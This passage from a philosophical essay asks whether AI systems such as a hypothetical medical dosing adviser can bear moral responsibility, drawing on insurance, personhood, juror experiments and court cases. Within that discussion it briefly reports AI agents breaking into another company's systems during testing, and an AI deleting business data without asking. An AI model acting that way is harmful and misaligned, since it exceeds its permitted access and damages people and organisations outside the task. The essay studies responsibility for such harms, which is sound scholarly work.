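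Courtenage thinks a machine would not become responsible by rewriting its own program, because it would evaluate the program using standards that came from its original design and could never fully escape them. But the same reasoning would mean that people could never reject their upbringing, and the mercenary who became a peace activist did reject what he had learned, even though he never escaped it completely.

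Courtenage's exception for weak design may also be larger than it seems. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to work out how. The developers of a language model give it far more guidance, but aims such as being helpful and honest also leave much open. Courtenage does not say how little guidance counts as weak design, so his argument excuses a machine built for one narrow purpose more clearly than a general-purpose model.

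The role Courtenage gives to human members raises another problem. Suppose a shipping company replaces its managers one by one with language models that follow the same procedures and make the same decisions, until no people are left. On List's account, the company could remain responsible if it still responded to moral reasons. Courtenage would have to say either that it stopped being responsible at some point or that the models had become free enough to take over the members' role. His view is more plausible if the members contribute an ability to care about the people on board the company's ships. Courtenage reports that the philosopher Stephanie Collins holds a related view, that a company can be responsible only if some human member is aware of doing wrong on its behalf.

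Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this problem by denying that either robots or groups are morally responsible. Readers who agree with them about companies will learn little about machines from comparing the two. If companies can be morally responsible, the hospital is a better candidate than the adviser, because it has human members and an ethics committee, and the adviser could count as one of its parts.

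### Insurance and electronic persons

The law can make something liable without deciding whether it deserves blame. According to a review by Bruce Sesnovich, Snapper asked in 1985 whether legislators should make machines themselves liable for the harm they cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the malpractice insurance he proposed would pay any compensation or fines a civil court ordered. Premiums would rise with claims, giving the people who paid them a reason to improve the system.

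Suppose again that the adviser overdoses one patient in 1,000 and treats 20,000 patients a year, and that each overdose leads to a payment of $50,000. The insurer would pay about 20 × $50,000 = $1 million a year, or $50 per patient treated. Halving the error rate would save $500,000 a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much each year on the improvement, as long as whoever pays the premium can also improve the adviser. If the hospital pays the premium and only the developers can change the model, the insurance gives the developers an incentive to improve it only if the hospital will pay more for a safer adviser.

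In a later chapter, *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care*, Snapper (1997) gave a similar reason for attributing some duties and responsibility to medical computers. Doing so would spread responsibility more widely, secure the benefits of using machines to support decisions, and avoid puzzles about who caused a harm and who could have foreseen it. These are good reasons for an insurance scheme but not evidence that a computer has done wrong, since the insurer would pay the same $50,000 whether the adviser ignored a blood test or made a mistake no doctor could have avoided.

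In a 2017 report on robotics, the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission explore a specific legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter condemning the resolution. The roboticist Noel Sharkey thought that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

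Supporters of electronic personhood compare it with corporate personhood, which lets companies own property, make contracts and appear in court. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* calls this an argument from expediency, since people invented corporate personhood to assign responsibility to complex organisations. Brensing (2026) proposes legal personhood as a precaution, to structure the responsibilities and economic powers of artificial entities whether or not they are moral persons.

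Legal personhood is a set of powers and duties that the law can give to almost anything. List would give it to AI systems only if this served human beings and other creatures whose interests matter in themselves. He suspected in 2021 that it would not serve them while the systems had limited autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joanna Bryson similarly argues that a society might find it convenient to treat some computers as moral agents, as a short cut to distributing responsibility, but does not have to build machines that invite this treatment.

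The practical difficulty is that an electronic person may not have enough money to compensate everyone it harms. If the adviser were an electronic person with $300,000, it could fully compensate six of the year's twenty patients. Compensating the other fourteen would require an insurer, or a law that kept the company liable as well. List's demand for adequate assets or insurance therefore matters more to patients than whether the adviser is called a "person".

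### The overdose under each proposal

| Proposal | What the adviser must be like | What happens after the overdose | What "responsible" or "accountable" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactive, autonomous and adaptive | The hospital modifies or deletes it | It was the source of a harmful act |
| Sullins | Independent, apparently well or ill intentioned, and attentive to its duties | His requirements leave this open, but it may have rights | It has duties much like a nurse's |
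| Stahl | Able to make decisions in a loose sense | The hospital bans it, or makes its use costly | Attaching a sanction to it does some good |
| Tigard | Open to at least one human way of holding others responsible | Staff could trace its tendency, question it or restrict it | It depends on the practice |
| List | Able to make moral judgments and act on them, with knowledge and control | Its assets or insurance pay, or its legal representative does | Nearly what it means for people, but without feeling |
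| Courtenage | Free enough from its design | He would excuse it if its design is tight | What it means for people |
| Snapper | Insured | The insurer pays and the premium rises | It owes compensation in civil law |
| Electronic personality | Sophisticated and autonomous | It pays for the damage | It has a legal duty to pay |

### Repairs and payments under a moral name?

An engineer might say that most of the table describes maintenance and bookkeeping. On this view, modifying the adviser is a repair, a premium is a business expense, and calling either one accountability doesn't make it a moral matter.

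Defenders of these proposals can reply that human responsibility often works in the same way. After a careless driver hits a cyclist, an insurer pays for the injury and a court may send the driver on a safety course. Courts also fine companies, even though, as Tigard notes, a company could not plausibly respond to punishment in the right way. If correction and compensation are ways of holding a driver or a company responsible, defenders may ask why they are not also ways of holding the adviser responsible.

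Under strict liability, a person can owe payment without being to blame, and payment does not always remove blame. A driver who hit a cyclist while reading a message still owes an apology after the insurer has paid in full. Correction can also occur without blame, as when a teacher corrects a beginner's pronunciation. The reply therefore shows that repairs and payments are an important part of how people deal with wrongdoing, but it does not show that a thing has done wrong because people repair or insure it.

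Replacing the adviser with a scanner that injures just as many patients is one way to test how much moral content a proposal has. Snapper's insurance could cover the scanner in exactly the same way. A ban of the kind Stahl proposes would put the same pressure on the scanner's owners. Floridi and Sanders would not call an ordinary scanner a moral agent, because it doesn't adapt, but the hospital would still repair or discard it. The engineer's complaint is largely correct for these proposals, although patients might welcome the money and the repairs.

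The complaint is less convincing against Tigard's use of answerability, because nobody can ask a scanner to defend a dose. It is weakest against Sullins and List, who require the machine to respond to duties or moral reasons. List's conversable machine is close to the learning, communicating computer that Coleman described. To license the adviser on List's terms, regulators would need evidence that it can recognise a nurse's doubt as a reason to recheck the dose, but in this case it repeated the figure.

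## Whether blaming the machine excuses people

Even if the adviser could recheck a dose for good reasons, regulators might hesitate to license it, because once they call a machine fit to be held responsible, the company that sells it can blame the machine. This worry is behind one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, the ease of blaming the computer.

In a 1994 article that Weckert reprinted, Nissenbaum pointed out that nobody excuses a murderer because the bullet killed the victim. Yet some people blame a computer to avoid responsibility, while others, such as an airline clerk whose booking system has failed, don't know who is responsible. Nissenbaum wanted society to find a person to answer for each job a computer takes over, without waiting for philosophers to settle whether computers really decide or think.

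People can also excuse themselves by pointing to a machine's expected error rate. This doesn't require treating the machine as an agent, so they could do it even if everyone agreed that computers are never responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical tumour detector that its engineers have shown to be 94 percent accurate. If it gives 60 wrong results in 1,000 cases, the engineers can reply that it is working as promised, but people decided that 94 percent was good enough. The developers of the dosing adviser could use the same excuse for an overdose rate of one in 1,000.

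Nissenbaum's worry contains two claims, which need different kinds of support:

- The psychological claim is that when people blame a machine, they blame the people behind it less.
- The moral claim is that if a machine really is to blame, the people behind it really are less to blame.

If only the psychological claim is true, we should be careful how we talk about machines, but that doesn't affect Coleman's conclusion. If the moral claim is true, building a responsible computer also gives its makers an excuse for its errors.

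### Interviews with computer science students

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, asked whether people who blame a computer mean it or are only using a figure of speech. They interviewed 29 computer science students at a Californian university for an hour and a half each. All the students were men, because too few women were taking the subject to interview equal numbers.

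The students considered two cases of computer error. In one, a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer that rated job seekers rejected a qualified worker. Each case had three versions: the computer worked without human involvement, someone with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly) operated it, or an expert with authority (such as the attending physician) oversaw it.

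Most of the students, 79 percent, thought that computers could make decisions, and 45 percent thought that they could have intentions. Some 83 percent thought computers had at least one of these abilities, and 41 percent thought they had both. But every student who said that computers make decisions also said that these decisions differ from human ones.

On average, 21 percent of the students, or about six, consistently blamed the computer for its error. Whether a person was involved made no significant difference to this percentage, but so few students blamed the computer that only a large difference would have shown up.

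The students' reasons are more revealing than the totals. The percentages below are shares of the reasons they gave.

| | Computers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons for blaming | The computer took part in the events that led to the harm (96%) | They fell below a reasonable standard, for example through negligence (80%) |
| Main reasons for not blaming | A computer lacks the kind of agency that would make it open to blame (97%) | They met a reasonable standard (55%) or deferred to an authority (41%) |

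The students who blamed the computer mostly held it causally responsible, in Hart's terms, as a storm can be. The students let people off by giving excuses, such as having taken reasonable care, but when they let the computer off, they almost always treated it as exempt from moral responsibility.

This makes the psychological claim less worrying than it seems from the 21 percent figure. Someone can think, without contradiction, that the computer set off the harm and that the hospital was negligent. Friedman and Millett did not report whether the students who blamed the computer blamed people any less. They still thought the result should concern designers.

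### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

A more recent experiment looked at what happens to a machine's share of the blame when people have to give it to someone else. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each juror judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records:

- A scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.
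- A man with a history of kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI system.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it.
- An AI system deletes business data that a manager had failed to protect.

The researchers taught the jurors that a party is legally at fault if it took less care than it reasonably should have, the harm would not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable. The jurors then divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. In the next round, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 percent among the other three.

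Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The AI received some fault in 97 of 389 records, or about 25 percent.

In the data case, one juror blamed the AI but not Z Inc., the company behind it, which is the kind of excuse Nissenbaum feared. The juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the files without asking anyone, and added, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc." Another juror gave the AI 35 percent but noted that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

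The jurors blamed the AI more often in the two cases where the researchers had made the company contribute to the harm. They assigned the AI some fault in 39.6 percent of the records for the manuscript and 37.1 percent for the deleted data, compared with 15.6 percent for the kidnapping and 9.5 percent for the weight-loss plan. The cases differ in other ways, but this pattern does not suggest that jurors blamed the AI mainly when they had no company to blame.

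Jurors who blamed the AI were at most slightly more likely to think that the AI systems they use every day can plan or feel. The correlations with planning and feeling were both about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many jurors may therefore have blamed the AI without thinking of it as anything like a person.

### Why the estimate runs from 27 to 73 percent

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of to the company. How much blame leaked depends on where one thinks it should have gone. Three jurors divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically in the first round but differed from one another in the second.

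| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's entire 15 percent to the company, so no blame leaked. Juror C gave more blame to the victim and the user and even reduced the company's share, so blame leaked by any measure.

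Juror B is the difficult case because the result depends on how the AI's blame is reassigned. One can argue that the company should take on all of it, as an employer takes on an employee's liability. The company should then have ended up with 55 percent rather than 47, so 8 points leaked. Alternatively, one can leave the AI out and scale up the other three shares until they total 100. The company's share becomes 40 ÷ 0.85, or about 47 percent, the victim's about 12 and the user's about 41. Those are juror B's figures, so by this standard nothing leaked.

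Of the 97 records that blamed the AI, blame leaked in 71 (73 percent), assuming the company should have absorbed everything. Assuming instead that the shares should have grown in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The second calculation leaves out two records in which the AI had received all the fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale up. The researchers ignored very small shifts in both calculations.

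The proportional standard has some legal support. When one defendant cannot pay, American courts that divide the unpaid share among the others usually do so in proportion to their fault. But an AI system differs from a bankrupt stranger because the company chose to use it. Whoever accepts the employer comparison should prefer the 73 percent figure, but we cannot learn from the experiment whether to accept that comparison.

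The choice can greatly affect how much compensation a victim receives. Suppose the author lost $100,000 and the law reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. The author would receive $90,000 under juror A's division but only $75,000 under juror C's.

In a final round, Nguyen and colleagues taught the jurors how the fault they assigned would affect compensation. Some jurors learned rules with a cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who bears half the fault or more. An on-screen calculator showed them who would pay what. If jurors assigned fault mainly to get victims paid, many should have moved their figures across the cut-off. They did so in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors whose rules had no cut-off. Those who did cross usually gave a new argument about the facts, or no explanation, and did not mention the money.

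The researchers concluded that lawmakers could safely let victims collect full compensation from any company or user who was careless with generative AI. This would help a victim when blame had shifted to a user who could not pay, but not in the 23 records where it had shifted only to the victim.

### What the experiments leave open

The jurors' figures had to add up to 100, so any share they gave to the AI had to come from someone else, whatever they believed about blame. To test the psychological claim, researchers would have to let people rate each party separately and see whether the ratings for the company fell when the machine seemed more blameworthy. Some jurors may also have changed their figures in the second round because they had reconsidered the case, and the estimates of leakage include those changes.

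Other research gives mixed results. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) report in *Who is responsible* that people tend to hold fewer people responsible for bad events than for good ones. This supports the psychological claim, since people who settle for one culprit may blame only the machine. But Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines had caused. They also cite one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more.

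Better experiments would still measure only whom people blame, which does not settle who deserves it. If 36 percent of jurors blame an AI system and 64 percent do not, that split is no evidence of whether the system was blameworthy, just as a wrongful conviction does not make a defendant guilty. Anyone who says blame "leaks" is also assuming a view about who should have received it, which is why Nguyen and colleagues had to calculate the leak in two ways.

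### Blame is not a fixed sum

John Ladd's remark that one person's responsibility does not rule out another's is the usual reply to the claim that blaming the machine excuses people. That claim would follow if each harm came with a fixed amount of blame. Nissenbaum supports Ladd's point with a murder case in which a judge treated three accused men as equally guilty conspirators, although it was almost certain which of them had fired the gun. She concluded that when several people are responsible together, each is fully accountable, however many contributed.

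Blame need not divide the way compensation does. If the injured patient is owed $50,000 and an insurer pays $30,000, the others owe only $20,000 between them. But if the nurse apologises for giving the dose, the hospital has no less to apologise for. Jurors divide fault into percentages partly because courts use the figures to divide money, so people can easily assume that blame must divide in the same way.

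Ladd also held that responsibility is more often indirect and remote than direct. The manager who decided months earlier that high doses did not need a doctor's signature may therefore be to blame, even though the adviser and the nurse were much closer to the harm.

Donald Gotterbarn, in another article that Weckert reprinted, described how software developers escape blame by pointing out how many people were at fault. In his example, a government abandons a new accounting system because its screens are hard to use. The consultant misunderstood the task, the client's manager did not involve the staff, and the designer never showed the staff a draft. Each of the three can point to the other two and conclude that nobody is to blame. Gotterbarn called this absurd, because anyone who argues this way has already identified three people who failed to do their jobs. Those three would still be to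 blame if a computer were also responsible.

### When another agent's choice does matter

A better argument for the moral claim does not assume a fixed amount of blame. If a man leaves a kitchen knife where a toddler can reach it, and the toddler hurts another child, the man is to blame. But suppose he lends the knife to an adult neighbour, who stabs someone. Unless he had some warning, he is not to blame, because the neighbour is a responsible agent who made his own decision. Engineers who turned the adviser from something like a toddler into something like an adult might likewise avoid blame for its errors.

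Bechtel held that people remain responsible for how well they prepare such a machine. The adviser's developers are more like a medical school than like the man with the knife, who did not raise his neighbour or teach him to use a blade. If a school graduates a student who cannot interpret a blood test, and she later poisons a patient with an overdose, she is to blame for the overdose and the school for letting her practise.

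If the school taught and examined her properly and she was careless anyway, only she is to blame. So a machine's responsibility could excuse its makers only if they had prepared it well. In that case there would be little to blame them for even if the machine were just a tool. The knife example therefore does not show that a company could escape blame for poor work by making its product more like a person.

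The staff who rely on the adviser could also have an excuse, but it would not depend on the adviser being responsible. A nurse may reasonably trust a scanner that has been accurate for years, though nobody thinks the scanner is a moral agent. The nurse's excuse in this case depends on whether there was good reason to trust the adviser even though the dose had already looked too high.

In a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coleman finds broad agreement that it is irresponsible for people to hand all responsibility to computers. Bechtel, who thought computers could be responsible, and Ladd, who thought the idea was nonsense, agree on this. Arthur Kuflik also agrees, and distinguishes two ways to keep oversight. People can be ready to overrule a computer in each case, or they can periodically review its record and decide whether to keep using it. Patients do something like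 the second when they accept most of their doctor's advice but change doctors after a run of bad results. A hospital could do both by letting nurses refuse any dose and having its safety committee review the adviser's recommendations every month.

The survey also describes how a writer named Cass divided the duties around expert systems, an older kind of program that gives specialist advice. The experts whose knowledge goes into the system must state the limits of that knowledge. Managers must make sure the people who need to know about possible problems hear of them. Users who know the subject must judge the advice critically, while users who don't must at least consult the system's explanations. If the adviser's developers knew it was unreliable for patients with poor kidney function and did not tell the hospital, they failed in one of these duties, regardless of what the adviser could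 have understood.

Sharing responsibility widely can also leave the blame with someone who barely controlled the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she finds that the public and the media tend to blame the nearest human operator, such as a pilot, instead of the technology or more senior decision-makers. Cooper and colleagues describe companies that encourage this by accusing users of misusing a product whose instructions were unclear. In the dosing case, the nearest operator is the nurse, who had at least asked about the dose. A rule that a person must always answer for the machine would do the patient little good if the hospital satisfied it by blaming the nurse.

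### Bryson's case for not building them

Joanna Bryson avoids most of this dispute by asking whether people should build responsible machines at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her 2018 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent is "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions".
2. People may well be able to build computers with the capacities that moral agency requires.
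3. Computers and systems of ethics are both things that people make and control.
4. No fact about computers therefore forces a society to build such machines or to count them as moral agents.
5. There is no coherent reason to create artificial agents with which people would have to compete for moral status.
6. People should therefore not create them.

Bryson uses "moral agent" differently from most of the writers discussed so far. By her definition, computers are moral agents if a society holds them responsible, so the society cannot be mistaken about this. McGeer's comparison with fashion describes the same sort of view. Someone who thinks a whole society could mistakenly blame computers will reject Bryson's definition, but can still accept her advice about what to build.

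The advice is compatible with Coleman's conclusion, because something can be possible and still be a bad idea. It also has an advantage over rules about how people should talk, because if companies never build machines that are fit to be blamed, nobody can truthfully say that the machine was at fault.

Coleman would answer that there is a coherent reason to build such machines. Hospitals are going to use machines for work in which mistakes injure people, and a machine that can recognise a patient's refusal as a reason to stop is safer than one that can't. The main weakness in Bryson's argument is that the abilities that would make the adviser a candidate for blame, such as responding to reasons and questioning its own conclusions, are largely the ones that would make it good at its job. Companies are likely to build machines with these abilities because they are useful, without intending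 to create a moral agent.

Bryson's advice is easier to follow for abilities that do not improve the adviser's work. A hospital has no obvious need for an adviser that can suffer, and building one would create a being that people could wrong. If responsibility requires feeling, as Véliz believes, developers can avoid creating responsible machines to the extent that they know how to build machines without feelings. But a company might create a responsible machine just by improving its product if responsibility requires only competence with moral reasons.

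### How courts and lawmakers have answered

The best-known legal case about blaming a chatbot is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While Moffatt was looking for flights, a chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Moffatt booked a flight and later learned from the airline's staff that the chatbot had been wrong.

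Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $812.02.

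Air Canada would probably have gained little even if the chatbot had been a responsible agent. Employees are responsible agents, and employers still have to pay for many of their mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which an employee's fault increased what the employer owed. The jury put 19 percent of the fault on the employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two figures, and the total of 64 percent exceeded the state's 60 percent threshold, which made the employer liable for all of the victim's compensation.

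California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else was also at fault. A company can therefore still try to show that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do, which is close to the argument behind Matthias's responsibility gap.

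Foreseeability is also central to a new case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI, not the agents. The Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. As with the adviser's overdoses, a company can foresee that poorly contained agents may attack someone, even if it can't predict whom.

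Other lawmakers have focused on the people and companies behind AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues report that a Colorado law of 2026 on discriminatory automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. In the European Union, strict liability will apply to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for consumer software in 1994, when software licences commonly disclaimed all responsibility for defects.

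### Why liability does not settle blame

A diplomat who runs over a pedestrian may be immune from lawsuits and still be to blame. Likewise, an AI system cannot be a defendant under current American law because it is not a legal person, and this would be true even if it understood that it was doing wrong. The lack of lawsuits against machines is therefore no evidence that they are blameless.

The rules on company liability don't show that AI systems can't be responsible agents. California's statute would make just as much sense if some were, because victims would still need someone who could pay and companies would still need a reason to be careful. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but it could decide who owed Moffatt a refund without considering whether a chatbot could understand a promise.

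A party can be liable without being to blame, as under strict liability. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable parties, who must compensate the victim, from accountable parties, who must come forward to answer for what they did.

Nissenbaum warned that treating liability as a substitute for accountability would obscure who was accountable. Once a victim has found one satisfactory source of compensation, there is little legal reason to pursue anyone else. If the adviser's manufacturer paid the injured patient in full, the case could end without anyone asking who at the hospital had left out the dose limit, or why the adviser did not recheck the blood test when the nurse questioned the dose.
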